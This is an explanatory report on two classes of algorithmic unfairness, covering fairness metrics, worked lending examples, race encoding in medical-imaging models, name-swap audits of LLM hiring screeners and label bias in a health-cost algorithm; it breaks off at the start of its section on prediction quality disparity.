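# Prediction outcome discrimination and prediction quality disparity: two classes of algorithmic unfairness

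## The taxonomy and the terms it needs

Algorithmic unfairness occurs when a predictive model systematically disadvantages some groups of people. Banks, employers and hospitals use such models to predict who will repay a loan, do well in a job or be readmitted. *Fairness in Deep Learning* (Du, Yang and colleagues, 2019) divides the problem into two classes. In prediction outcome discrimination, people receive unfavourable predictions because of the group they belong to. One example in the survey is a loan system that marks down applicants from certain ZIP codes (US postcodes) and so disadvantages applicants of certain races. In prediction quality disparity, the model is less accurate for one group than for another. The survey's example is face-analysis software that performs poorly on women with darker skin. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three such systems for a 2018 paper and found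 that error rates in classifying gender were as high as 34.7% for darker-skinned women but at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men.

A loan system may predict repayment reasonably well and still show prediction outcome discrimination, because this kind of unfairness concerns who is refused and on what grounds. Face-analysis software that doesn't work for some people shows prediction quality disparity, even if it isn't used to refuse anyone anything.

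### Classifiers, labels and groups

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into categories. It takes in features, which are the facts available about a case (an income, a postcode, the pixels of a photograph), and outputs a prediction. When there are only two categories, the prediction is either 1 ("positive") or 0 ("negative"). The label is the correct answer, such as whether a borrower repaid a loan.

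Labels come from records, which can reflect past prejudice. *Fair Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2022) points out that if doctors have historically referred too few African American women for a procedure, a prediction that matches the records perfectly will understate those women's need for it. Most fairness measures treat the label as the truth, so biased labels distort them too.

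A "positive" label also does not always mean a good outcome. In Du and colleagues' formulas, 1 stands for the favourable outcome. In Stanford's course chapter *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, the label records things such as whether a borrower defaulted, so 1 stands for the unfavourable outcome.

A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as race, sex or age, by which auditors group people when they check a model for unfairness. A group's base rate is the share of its members whose recorded label is positive. If 60 of 100 applicants from a group repay their loans, the base rate is 60%.

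Training sets the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers that turn features into a prediction. Ordinary training, which specialists call empirical risk minimisation, picks the parameters that give the lowest average error over the whole training set. Liu, Chaudhary and Wang (2023), in *Towards Trustworthy and Aligned Machine Learning*, write it in a form equivalent to this:

choose θ to minimise (1/n) × Σ loss( f(x; θ), y )

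Here θ stands for the parameters, f(x; θ) for the prediction on a case with features x, y for its label and n for the number of cases. The loss grows as the prediction gets further from the label. The formula does not distinguish between groups, so each group counts in proportion to its share of the data. With 900 examples from one group and 100 from another, one percentage point of error in the larger group counts as much as nine points in the smaller one.

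### Measuring a gap between groups

Some researchers measure fairness between individuals, holding that similar people should get similar predictions, but this principle doesn't specify what counts as similar. Du and colleagues follow the more common practice of comparing statistics across groups. In a hypothetical example, a lender's model decides on 100 applicants from each of two groups, A and B, and the true outcomes are known.

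| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay, approved | 48 | 8 |
| Would repay, refused | 12 | 12 |
| Would default, approved | 8 | 8 |
| Would default, refused | 32 | 72 |
| Total | 100 | 100 |

The base rates are 60% in group A (48 + 12) and 20% in group B (8 + 12).

The selection rate is the share of a group that the model predicts to be positive, which here means approved. It is 56% in group A and 16% in group B. Demographic parity requires equal selection rates. In practice, researchers allow some slack by dividing the disadvantaged group's rate by the other group's and comparing the ratio with a threshold, which Du and colleagues say is usually 0.8. The lender's ratio is 16/56, or about 0.29, so it clearly fails this test.

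The 0.8 threshold comes from American employment law. Under the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures of 1978, federal agencies generally take a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. On June 9, 2026, however, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the guidelines were unlawful and unconstitutional, and the federal personnel office, OPM, then removed references to them from its own regulations. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) sent a proposed rescission to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The National Law Review reported that final action was planned for November 2026, with effect from January 2027. Computer scientists can keep 0.8 as a convention regardless, but Fairlearn's *Common fairness metrics*, the guide to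 a software library for fairness checks, had already warned of a "very common misuse" of the four-fifths rule. Regulators meant the rule as a rough screen for hiring procedures, so a ratio of 0.81 does not certify that a model is fair.

Demographic parity ignores the labels. Du and colleagues count this as an advantage in fields such as employment, credit and criminal justice, where reliable labels may not exist. But even a model that approved exactly the people who would repay would have a ratio of 0.33, because it would approve 60% of group A and 20% of group B.

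Equal opportunity requires groups to have equal true positive rates. The true positive rate is the share of positively labelled people whom the model predicts to be positive. In group A the model approves 48 of the 60 good borrowers, or 80%. In group B it approves 8 of 20, or 40%, so a creditworthy applicant from group B has half the chance of a loan that one from group A has. Equalized odds also requires equal false positive rates. The false positive rate is the share of negatively labelled people whom the model wrongly predicts to be positive. The lender's model has a false positive rate of 20% in group A (8 of 40) and 10% in group B (8 of 80), so it violates both conditions of equalized odds.

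Accuracy parity, which Du and colleagues call predictive quality parity, requires equal overall error rates across groups. The lender's model meets this requirement because, for every 100 applicants in each group, it refuses 12 good borrowers and approves 8 bad ones. But those 100 applicants include 60 good borrowers in group A and only 20 in group B, so the model refuses 20% of good borrowers in group A and 60% in group B despite its equal accuracy.

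Could the lender repair its model so as to pass every test? Not while the base rates differ, unless it gives up on predicting anything. Write b for a group's base rate. Its selection rate is then

(true positive rate × b) + (false positive rate × (1 − b))

Suppose the lender achieves equalized odds, with a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 20% in both groups. Group A's selection rate stays at 56% and group B's rises to 32%. The remaining gap of 24 points is the difference between the true and false positive rates (0.6) multiplied by the difference in base rates (0.4). It disappears only if the base rates are equal or the model approves good and bad borrowers equally often, which would make it useless. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) presents the same conflict graphically, showing that a classifier that performs well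 has to trade demographic parity (also called statistical parity) against equalized odds when base rates are unequal.

On real data, too, a model can look much more unfair by one measure than by another. Du and colleagues trained a small neural network on the Adult Census Income dataset, which has 48,842 records, with gender as the protected attribute. The network's demographic parity ratio was 0.347, far below the threshold and slightly worse than the 0.386 already present in the data. Its true positive rates differed by only 9.4 percentage points.

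### The two classes as Du and colleagues define them

The survey is about deep neural networks, which pass an input through a series of layers. Each layer computes new numbers from those of the layer before. The numbers in the middle layers are the network's internal representation of the input, and people usually cannot interpret them.

Du and colleagues define prediction outcome discrimination as "unfavourable treatment of people due to the membership of certain demographic groups". Because the treatment must be "due to" membership, a low selection rate alone does not meet this definition. The model must also rely on information that reveals membership. It can do so without a column for race or gender in its data, through proxies, which are features such as a postcode that can stand in for the protected attribute. Such columns are often missing, because raw text and images do not come with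 them and the law often forbids companies to collect that information.

Du and colleagues split this class in two. In discrimination via input, an investigator can trace the problem to particular features. The ZIP codes in the loan example belong here, and so does a recruiting tool that rates men as better qualified. In discrimination via representation, that search fails, for example because the input is an image or has too many features to check one by one, and the investigator has to look for group membership in the network's middle layers. In one of the survey's examples, a network can tell a patient's self-reported sex from a picture of the retina, although eye specialists see no sign of it there.

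The two headings differ more in where to look for discrimination than in the kind of wrong involved. A network that takes in a ZIP code also turns it into an internal representation, so the same model could fall under both. In the retina example, the network's ability to work out a patient's sex does not show that its diagnoses depend on it. Du and colleagues' procedure for detecting this kind of discrimination first checks whether the network has learned the protected concept, then separately measures how much the concept contributes to the prediction.

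In "feature-class correlation", "class" means the protected class, the race or gender a person belongs to. Du and colleagues use the word this way when they write of features "highly correlated with class membership". One of their examples is a surname, which can indicate race. In machine learning "class" normally means the category a model predicts, but with that meaning, every feature that helps to predict the label would be unfair by their account.

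Prediction quality disparity means that a model's predictions are of lower quality for some groups than for others. Unlike the definition of prediction outcome discrimination, this definition does not include a cause. Du and colleagues say only that the disparity is "usually" due to the under-representation of some groups in the training data. Anyone with labelled test data and a record of group membership can therefore establish a quality disparity by counting errors, whereas establishing prediction outcome discrimination requires showing why the model made the predictions it did.

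### Four contrasts in one division

Besides defining the two classes, the survey remarks on their causes, measures, harms and remedies. Together, these remarks make four contrasts between the classes, all of which the single division has to capture.

| | Prediction outcome discrimination | Prediction quality disparity |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Proxies, in the features or in the internal representation | Too little data about a group, or data of poor quality |
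| Measure | Demographic parity, equal opportunity, equalized odds | Accuracy parity |
| Harm | Lost opportunities and resources, such as jobs and loans | Poor service, such as face recognition that fails |
| Remedy | Remove or suppress information about the group | Collect, generate or borrow more data about the group |

The row on harms and most of the causes and remedies are explicit in the survey. The row on measures is partly reconstructed, because Du and colleagues introduce the measures without assigning them to classes. They use them fairly consistently, though. They describe the face-analysis results as violating accuracy parity, while in their experiments on discrimination via input they report the other three measures and give accuracy only for all groups combined.

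If the four contrasts always occur together, the taxonomy is very useful for diagnosis. An engineer who finds an accuracy gap can infer that the training data include too few people from some group, and collect more. If the contrasts don't always occur together, the same inference leads the engineer to the wrong remedy. The survey's examples give some reason to doubt that they do. One of its examples of discrimination is a system that predicts whether inmates will reoffend and rates black inmates "high risk" three times as often as white ones. That gap in selection rates is not by itself evidence of a proxy. The survey lists models that predict deaths in intensive care and readmission to psychiatric hospitals under quality disparity, although Du and colleagues say that harms in this class usually arise in "general applications" and not in high-stakes ones. The remedies also overlap a little,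 with "balanced dataset collection" listed for one class and "diverse dataset collection" for the other. The rest of this report examines whether the four contrasts occur together.

### Who has taken the division up

Liu and colleagues later kept the two classes, outcome discrimination and quality disparity, but defined both by cause. Outcome discrimination means that a model uses certain attributes to predict, for instance by learning an association between ethnicity and salary. Quality disparity means that a model fails on certain cases "because of their lack of representation in the data", as when a model trained on Caucasian faces does badly on Asian ones. Du and colleagues described underrepresentation as the usual cause of quality disparity, whereas Liu and colleagues make it part of the definition. Under this wording, an accuracy gap with another cause fits neither class.

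Liu and colleagues also give different remedies for the two classes. For outcome discrimination, they describe penalising a model during training when a second model can recover the protected attribute from the first model's internal representation. For quality disparity, they describe giving extra weight to examples from the minority. However, they add that some researchers treat quality disparity by aligning data distributions, and that this can lead to the same kind of equation as the methods for outcome discrimination.

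*FairFLRep* (Openja, Arcaini and colleagues, 2025) appears to be the latest paper that clearly adopts the taxonomy. It presents a method for finding and correcting the parts of a trained network that produce biased predictions. It uses the whole scheme, including the split between input and representation and the retina example. But it lists facial recognition with hiring and lending as a field where discrimination affects access to resources, whereas Du and colleagues used facial recognition to illustrate quality disparity. The method also mixes the two classes. Its stated target is disparities in "predictive quality parity", the survey's name for accuracy parity, but its fairness is evaluated with demographic parity (as both a difference and a ratio), equalized odds and false positive rates.

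Du, Zou and Hu, three of the survey's four authors, later used a similar pair of categories. With Feng, they divided fairness in healthcare into equal allocation and equal performance, a distinction they credit to earlier work on health. The distinction depends on what a system distributes, medical resources or accurate predictions, and not on the causes of unfairness. Feng and colleagues also place equal opportunity and equalized odds under performance. That placement changes the assessment of the invented lender's model, which satisfies accuracy parity but performs far worse for group B when quality is measured by equal opportunity.

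Legal scholars have described something close to the second class. In *Differential Validity in Fair Lending*, Caro, Gillis and Nelson (2026) argue that American enforcement of fair-lending law pays too little attention to "validity disparities" across protected groups, and that this gap in enforcement may do more harm as lenders rely more on advanced statistical methods.

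## Prediction outcome discrimination

A lender cannot make its model ignore race just by deleting the race column from its data, an approach known as "fairness through unawareness". Other features, such as a postcode and a surname, may together reveal a person's race even if none does so alone. Hardt (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Machine Learning*, calls these redundant encodings.

Prediction outcome discrimination can arise without anyone intending it. Ordinary training favours any pattern that lowers the average error, whatever its cause. If a lender's past decisions favoured one group, a feature that reveals group membership helps to predict those decisions, so training gives it weight.

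### A model that sees only the postcode

Suppose that 100 people from group A and 100 from group B apply for loans. In the past, the lender approved 60% of applicants from group A and 40% from group B. In group A, 80% of people live in postcode 1 and 20% in postcode 2, and in group B the proportions are reversed. Within each group, the chance of approval was the same in both postcodes. The postcode therefore predicts past decisions only because it indicates which group an applicant probably belongs to.

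| | Postcode 1 | Postcode 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Group A applicants | 80 | 20 |
| Group A, approved in the past | 48 | 12 |
| Group B applicants | 20 | 80 |
| Group B, approved in the past | 8 | 32 |
| Past approval rate, both groups | 56% | 44% |

The lender trains a model on these decisions, using postcode as the only input. The model's best estimate for each applicant is the past approval rate in their postcode, which is 56% in postcode 1 and 44% in postcode 2. With a cut-off at 50%, the model approves everyone in postcode 1 and refuses everyone in postcode 2. It therefore approves 80% of group A and 20% of group B, so the gap between the groups grows from 20 percentage points to 60.

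An accuracy check would not reveal this, because the model's predictions differ from the past labels in 44% of cases in both groups. In group A, the model approves 32 people whom the lender had refused and refuses 12 whom the lender had approved. In group B, the numbers are 12 and 32.

Deleting the group column narrowed the gap in approval rates from 100 percentage points to 60. With the column, the model would have estimated 60% for group A and 40% for group B, so the same cut-off would have approved all of group A and none of group B. The remaining gap is three times the gap in the lender's past decisions.

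### Bias amplification

When a model's predictions differ more between groups than its training data do, researchers speak of bias amplification. *BRIDGE the Gap* (2026), a paper on the automated scoring of English language learners, measures it by subtraction:

amplification = gap in the predictions − gap in the data

For the postcode model, amplification is 60 − 20 = 40 points. The paper also breaks amplification down into classification errors. This is possible because a group's selection rate exceeds its base rate by its wrongful approvals minus its wrongful refusals. In the example, that is 32 − 12 = 20 points for group A and 12 − 32 = −20 points for group B, and the difference between the two is the 40 points of amplification. Both groups have the same number of errors, but most errors in group A are wrongful approvals and most in group B are wrongful refusals.

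The cut-off causes most of the amplification here. The model's average estimate is 53.6% for group A and 46.4% for group B, a gap of 7.2 points. If a lender approved applicants at random, using each applicant's estimate as the probability of approval, the original gap would shrink. The cut-off turns even a small difference in estimates into a yes or no, and everyone in a postcode gets the same answer. A model with features that separated good applicants from bad ones within each group would amplify the gap less, and a model that reproduced every past decision would not amplify it at all.

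A simple statistical model trained on real data can also amplify a disparity. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) describes a test of logistic regression on the COMPAS dataset of American defendants. The disparity in favourable outcomes between Black people and everyone else was larger in the model's predictions than in the data. The effect can also be slight, as in the census experiment by Du and colleagues.

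Much of the recent theory uses the term "bias amplification" differently. *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* (Subramonian, Bell and colleagues, 2024) takes the gap in error between two groups when one model learns from both, and divides it by the gap when each group has its own model. If the ratio exceeds 1, the shared model amplifies bias. The analysis covers a form of linear regression and a simplified neural network, where a shared model can amplify bias even when the groups are equally large and the data contain no misleading correlations. Making the model bigger does not always close the gap, but stopping training at the right moment can reduce amplification.

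*When majority rules, minority loses* (Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues, 2025) reaches a less encouraging conclusion about short training. It studies gradient descent, the usual training procedure, which adjusts a model's parameters in small steps to reduce its error. When a minority is very small, its errors barely affect the total error, so training first approaches a "stereotypical" model, which fits only the majority. The model that takes everyone into account has similar parameters, but the steps towards it are tiny. In an image-sorting experiment with a minority of about 3%, the two models' parameters differed by only 0.6%, but training took an average of 469 further passes through the data to get from the first model to the second.

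So longer training may help a tiny minority but hurt in other conditions, and the two papers don't support a general rule about training time. Both papers also concern unequal errors, which the postcode model does not have. A finding that "models amplify bias" is hard to interpret without knowing which gap the researchers measured.

### Group membership inside the network

Du and colleagues' category of discrimination via representation covers data such as photographs, which have no column for a proxy like postcode. Their retina example is based on *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning* (2017). The researchers trained networks on data from 284,335 patients and predicted sex with an AUC of 0.97. The AUC is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen member of one category a higher score than a randomly chosen member of the other.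 Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. A later paper, *Prediction of Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Images using CNNs* (2024), reached 0.95 by combining both eyes.

*AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya et al.) showed that neural networks could also identify patients' self-reported race from chest X-rays and other scans, which radiologists cannot do. The cue need not be anatomical. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026) cites an experiment that identified race using only the number of pixels at each level of grey in an X-ray.

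The same information is present in foundation models, large networks that developers reuse for many tasks. *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (2026) reports that, on a large collection of chest X-rays, a simple classifier could predict patients' race from the internal representations of three such models with an AUC of 0.68 to 0.78, and their sex with an AUC of 0.89 to 1.00. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* also found that a chest X-ray model encoded race far better than radiologists could recognize it.

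According to Du and colleagues, a network that has learned group membership this way will base decisions on it, but none of these experiments tests whether it does.

### Encoding and use

*Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2021) explains the gap with coloured shapes. A network trained to sort objects by colour may compute features that would also let someone sort them by shape. Its final layer, which turns features into a prediction, can still give shape no weight.

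They then examined the test that Gichoya's team had relied on. An investigator takes a network trained to detect disease, freezes it, replaces its final layer and trains the new layer to predict race. If the new layer can do so, the network's features contain information about race. With the disease network, the new layer predicted race with AUCs of 0.78 to 0.80, depending on the racial group. But a network trained only on everyday photographs scored 0.77 to 0.79, and an untrained network with random parameters scored 0.67 to 0.75. Success on this test therefore cannot establish that a network uses race to detect disease, although failure can rule it out.

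Glocker and colleagues also looked at the directions in which the disease network's features varied most. The main direction separated sick patients from healthy ones, and they saw no obvious pattern of race or sex along it. Using statistical tests, they did find some association between being Black and the output for pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs). They concluded that there was no strong evidence that the models used race, but warned that their methods could miss weak effects.

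*The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) makes the best case that models use the protected attributes they encode. The team trained thousands of models with different settings and compared how well a new final layer could predict a protected attribute with how much error rates differed between groups. The two rose together, with correlations between 0.59 and 0.82 depending on the disease and the attribute. Yang and colleagues accept that encoding does not by itself imply use. Their better evidence is that some training methods designed to remove demographic shortcuts closed the gaps in error rates with little loss of performance, at least on data from the same source as the training data.

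Even so, a gap in error rates is ambiguous evidence that a model uses race. Glocker and colleagues drew new test samples in which racial groups had similar ages and rates of disease. For the label "no finding", the gaps in one of their two datasets seemed to vanish, while for pleural effusion a disadvantage for Black patients remained. Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, checked 117 chest X-ray models at two hospitals. At one hospital, false positive rates differed significantly by race in 107 models, typically by 12 false alarms per 100 X-rays without the finding. At the other, they differed in 54 models, typically by 6. The same pattern appeared when the underlying network had random parameters, so a network can produce it without having learned anything about race. The classifiers may still have used race, since Glocker and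 colleagues could read some race information even from random features.

### Three ways to look for it

Du and colleagues describe three methods. The first starts from the model's most important features, the second starts from the investigator's suspicions, and the third is for cases where no single feature causes the discrimination.

Feature attribution scores each input by how much it contributed to a prediction. The investigator takes the highest-scoring features and separates those that are relevant to the task from those that are "fairness sensitive". If a loan model relies most on surname and ZIP code, Du and colleagues say that one can assert racial discrimination. That conclusion is premature, because attribution shows that the model relies on ZIP code but not why ZIP code was useful. In the worked example it was useful only as a clue to group membership, but a real ZIP code might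 also reflect local unemployment.

Swapping is closer to an experiment, because the investigator changes a suspect feature, leaves everything else alone and averages the change in prediction over many cases. In Du and colleagues' example, investigators put common African American and European American first names into otherwise similar sentences and ran them through systems that rate emotion. The systems consistently gave the sentences with African American names higher scores for anger, fear and sadness. The method tests only the feature the investigator changes, so a model that passes a name test may still respond to an address or a way of speaking.

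Concept activation vectors are for discrimination via representation. Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, set out the construction:

1. Collect examples of the concept, such as pictures of women, and a set of random examples.
2. Run both sets through the network and record the activations (the numbers computed) in one of its layers.
3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations.
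4. Take the direction perpendicular to the boundary between them. This is the concept vector, v.

The investigator then measures what happens to a prediction when the activations move a little way along v:

sensitivity = (gradient of the prediction with respect to the activations) · v

A positive sensitivity means that more of the concept raises the prediction, and a negative one means that more of the concept lowers it. Steps 1 to 4 test whether the network encodes the concept, and the sensitivity shows whether the network uses it. In a network trained to recognise doctors, the concept "not woman" sharply raised the network's confidence that a picture showed a doctor. The reliability of the result depends on the examples. If the women in the pictures also dress differently from the people in the random set, the vector will partly represent clothing.

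Yasser, Phunjanna and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder*, apply a harder test of whether a network uses demographic information, by disabling the part suspected of carrying it. They had CLIP, which matches images with text, name the occupation of people in 25,416 photographs. It labelled 78.2% of female doctors as nurses, against 39.4% of male doctors. Using concept vectors, the team picked out four of the network's 384 attention heads (components that each pass on part of the information) as carriers of gender. They replaced the output of those heads with its average over all images, so that it no longer varied with the picture. The association between gender and predicted occupation fell from 0.381 to 0.362 on a scale from 0 to 1, and accuracy rose slightly. Disabling randomly chosen heads from the same layers did not have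 this effect. So the network was using gender, but about 95% of the association remained, and the same procedure gave weaker and less consistent results for age.

### Name-swap audits in hiring

Swapping is also the standard way to audit language models that screen job applicants. These audits matter in practice because screening software can lead to lawsuits. In June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, which makes such software, must face class-action claims of discrimination against Black applicants, women and older workers.

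Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026. They took 6,006 real entry-level job postings and wrote four pairs of fictitious candidates for each, which made 24,024 pairs. The candidates in each pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, and differed only in whether their name was distinctively Black or distinctively White. Each model had to answer "yes" or "no" to whether the candidate should get a phone interview. A second comparison used male and female names in 48,048 pairs.

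The oldest model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, chose White-sounding names more often, by 2.12 percentage points. That is slightly more than the 1.6 points that Kline, Rose and Walters found in 2022 when they sent fictitious applications to 108 large American companies. No later model significantly favoured White-sounding names. Seven favoured Black-sounding names by margins that survived a correction for multiple testing, and the largest gap was 3.01 points, in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. Gaps for five of the models show the pattern:

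| Model | Race gap (positive favours White-sounding names) | Gender gap (positive favours male names) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | −0.37 | −0.03 (not significant) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.14 (not significant) | +0.11 (not significant) |

Gao and colleagues suggest that the later stages of training, when developers shape a model's behaviour, first overcorrected the old bias and then moved towards neutrality. This is plausible, but only one model in the panel dates from 2023, and the audit did not test the training. The reversed gaps also count as prediction outcome discrimination under Du and colleagues' definition, which covers unfavourable treatment of any group.

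Average gaps also understate how often a name changes the decision. In Llama-3.1-8B, changing the name changed the decision in 3,643 pairs (15%), but most of these changes cancelled out, leaving the gap of 3 points. *Bias in the Tails* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le et al., 2026) found something similar in nearly a million résumé summaries by four models. Swapping the names left the facts in the summaries largely stable but subtly changed the evaluative language, mostly at the extremes. When another language model then judged the candidates from these summaries, its judgments were unstable in both directions, which an audit of average gaps can miss.

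Other audits have produced conflicting evidence on whether there is an average effect. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) reviews several. One, with more than 750,000 prompts, found that models favoured White female-sounding names in hiring and salary recommendations. Vohra and Ravikiran preregistered tests of hiring, lending and medical triage, and none of their 36 planned comparisons remained significant after correction. Asking the models to rank applicants rather than rate them affected the results about as much as the names did. The review also cites evidence that models judge people by dialect, and that the prose of a résumé reveals demographic identity even after names are removed. Finding no effect of names is therefore weak evidence that race doesn't affect a model's decisions.

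### When the protected attribute is a real risk factor

Alzheimer's disease is much more common among people in their eighties than among people in their fifties. A screening model that explicitly uses age, a protected attribute, will flag more old people. Demographic parity would require it to flag both age groups at the same rate, which would mean missing older patients or needlessly alarming younger ones. Hardt makes the same point about heart failure, which is more common in men, and says that removing all correlation with sex would be "neither realistic nor desirable".

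Du and colleagues' definition requires "unfavourable" treatment, which depends partly on how the model's predictions are used. Older people benefit from the model's use of age if a flag leads to an appointment at a memory clinic, but they are worse off if an insurer uses the same flag to raise their premiums.

Disease can also resemble ageing, which makes it hard to tell whether a model uses age. Glaucoma and ageing both change the optic disc, the spot where the optic nerve leaves the eye. If an investigator erases age from a network's features and glaucoma detection gets worse, the model may have been treating old-looking eyes as diseased, or the erasure may have removed genuine signs of glaucoma. In *Shortcut or Overlap?*, Sharma (2026) calls the first a shortcut and the second an overlap, and distinguishes them by matching each patient who has the disease with a healthy one of nearly the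 same age and, where numbers allow, the same sex. Age no longer predicts disease within these pairs, so erasing it should not make detection worse if the model was using a shortcut, but still would if there is an overlap.

Sharma ran the test on six foundation models for retinal photographs and chest X-rays. Before matching, erasing age and sex reduced performance in every case, by up to 0.09 AUC on a small glaucoma dataset. After matching, no loss exceeded 0.005, the smallest loss the test could detect, so he classes them all as shortcuts. The models could still detect glaucoma in the matched eyes, with AUCs of 0.72 to 0.80.

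In the small glaucoma dataset, the healthy subjects tended to be younger, so part of the link between age and disease came from how its compilers chose them. But Sharma's definition of a shortcut also covers links that hold in the whole population, as the link with age does for Alzheimer's. He considers any shortcut unfair because the model may flag a healthy older patient. A doctor who orders more tests for older patients takes the same risk, usually with good reason. The shortcut test can establish how a model uses age, but not whether it should.

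Plečko and Bareinboim (2023), in *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity*, offer a formal way to record the answer. They divide the link between a protected attribute and a prediction into pathways, such as a direct effect, an effect through education and an association through the place where someone lives. Law and social consensus then decide which pathways "business necessity" permits. Along a forbidden pathway, the effect on the prediction must be zero. Along a permitted one, it must equal the effect on the real outcome:

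effect of attribute on prediction = effect of attribute on outcome

Forbidding every pathway leads to demographic parity, while permitting every pathway leads to predictive parity, under which a given prediction implies the same chance of the outcome in each group. The equation also rules out amplifying a difference through a permitted feature, so a lender allowed to use postcodes would still be at fault for turning a 20-point difference into a 60-point one.

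### When the labels are skewed

The discussion so far has assumed that the label measures what it should. The best-known case where it didn't is described in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019). American health systems used a commercial algorithm to choose patients with complex needs for extra help. It predicted how much a patient's care would cost, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more. But Black patients had less access to care. *Beyond Model Interpretability* (2024) reports that their care cost $1,800 a year less than that of White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Black patients were therefore considerably sicker than White patients with the same risk score. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise the percentage of Black patients receiving extra help from 17.7 to 46.5.

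Specialists call this label bias. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* defines it as the use of a biased stand-in for what the developers want to predict. Medical papers often call cost a "proxy" for need, but this kind of proxy replaces the label, unlike the postcode, which stood in for the protected attribute.

The detection methods are little help in such a case. *Beyond Model Interpretability* argues that explanations of the model would probably show that cost matters but would not expose the inequality behind it. Swapping patients' names would change nothing if the names were not among the model's inputs. Obermeyer and colleagues found the bias by comparing the scores with a separate measure of health, which many auditors do not have.

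The algorithm's manufacturer confirmed the bias on data from more than 3.5 million patients, according to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*. It then worked with the researchers on a new label that combined predicted costs with predicted chronic conditions, which reduced the bias by 86% on one measure. Whether such a change sacrifices accuracy depends on how accuracy is measured. *Testing the Fairness-Accuracy Improvability of Algorithms* (2024) found that a better algorithm could reduce the disparity without losing accuracy in predicting health, but the evidence did not support this conclusion when accuracy was measured on cost.

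Diagnoses raise the same problem as health costs. A model that learns from diagnoses will underestimate diabetes among people who rarely see a doctor. *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (2024) cites an estimate that 29% of uninsured Americans with diabetes are undiagnosed, compared with 16% of those with insurance.

Label bias only partly fits Du and colleagues' first class. Black patients were treated unfavourably for reasons related to race, but an algorithm that predicts cost need not rely on anyone's race to produce that result. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that the decisive fault was the choice of cost to represent need, rather than model bias in the conventional sense. An engineer who removed racial information from the model would therefore still leave it predicting the wrong target.

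### Why correlation with a group may not be enough

Du and colleagues move quickly from finding that a model relies on surnames and ZIP codes to concluding that it discriminates. But groups differ in many ways, so many useful features correlate with some protected attribute. If correlation were enough, almost every accurate model would discriminate, and the word would no longer identify a wrong. Discrimination must therefore require something more, and the usual candidate is that the features are irrelevant.

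*Relative notions of fairness*, a chapter of an online textbook, describes this as perhaps the most common account of why discrimination is wrong. On a narrow view of equal opportunity, which requires only that similarly qualified people get similar chances, an employer that needs accountants does nothing wrong by asking for an accounting qualification, even if one group holds it more often than another. *Simulating Biases for Interpretable Fairness in Offline and Online Classifiers* (2025) makes a related distinction, taken from an earlier review, between "explainable" and "unexplainable" discrimination.

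One reply is that relevance depends on a goal, which the decision maker chooses. In the chapter's example, an employer wants workers who will accept low pay. Sensitivity to pay is then relevant, but few people would call the result equal opportunity. In the health-cost case, past spending was highly relevant to future spending, but the mistake was choosing to predict spending.

A relevant feature can also be needlessly coarse. The chapter's example is a fire service that rejects women because they are on average less likely to meet its strength requirements, when it could give every applicant a fitness test. The postcode model has the same fault. Approving everyone would disagree with the past labels half the time, and using the postcode reduces that to 44%, so the postcode is statistically relevant. But it doesn't help distinguish who deserves a loan within each group. A lender could do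 better by using income or repayment history, without judging people by their neighbours.

The most demanding reply concerns past injustice. Suppose that members of group B have lower incomes because employers used to discriminate against them. Income is relevant to repayment, but refusing them loans because of it harms them again for the same wrong. The chapter describes a "middle view" on which decision makers should partly discount differences with unjust origins. It also acknowledges that, taken to its conclusion, this view might require a bank to approve a large loan for someone who cannot repay it.

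Some scholars want algorithms to give explicit priority to historically marginalised groups, because group-blind systems do not address the underlying injustice. In *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2025) studied what 1,193 people thought of such systems in two experiments, one about hiring and one about bail. Participants of every political leaning approved of algorithms that ignored group membership and condemned those that favoured privileged groups, but they disagreed about algorithms that favoured marginalised groups. In the hiring experiment, liberals rated these as highly as group-blind ones, while conservatives rated them as badly as discriminatory ones. Part of the disagreement was about which groups, if any, are marginalised. Telling participants that the field was unjust did not change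 their opinions.

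## Prediction quality disparity

Ordinary training minimises the average error, so it favours whichever group supplies most of the examples. Du and colleagues attribute most cases of prediction quality disparity to this. They write that a model will fit the majority if it cannot fit every group well at once. One of their examples of imbalance is ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, in which females make up only 41.62% of the images and people over 60 hardly appear.

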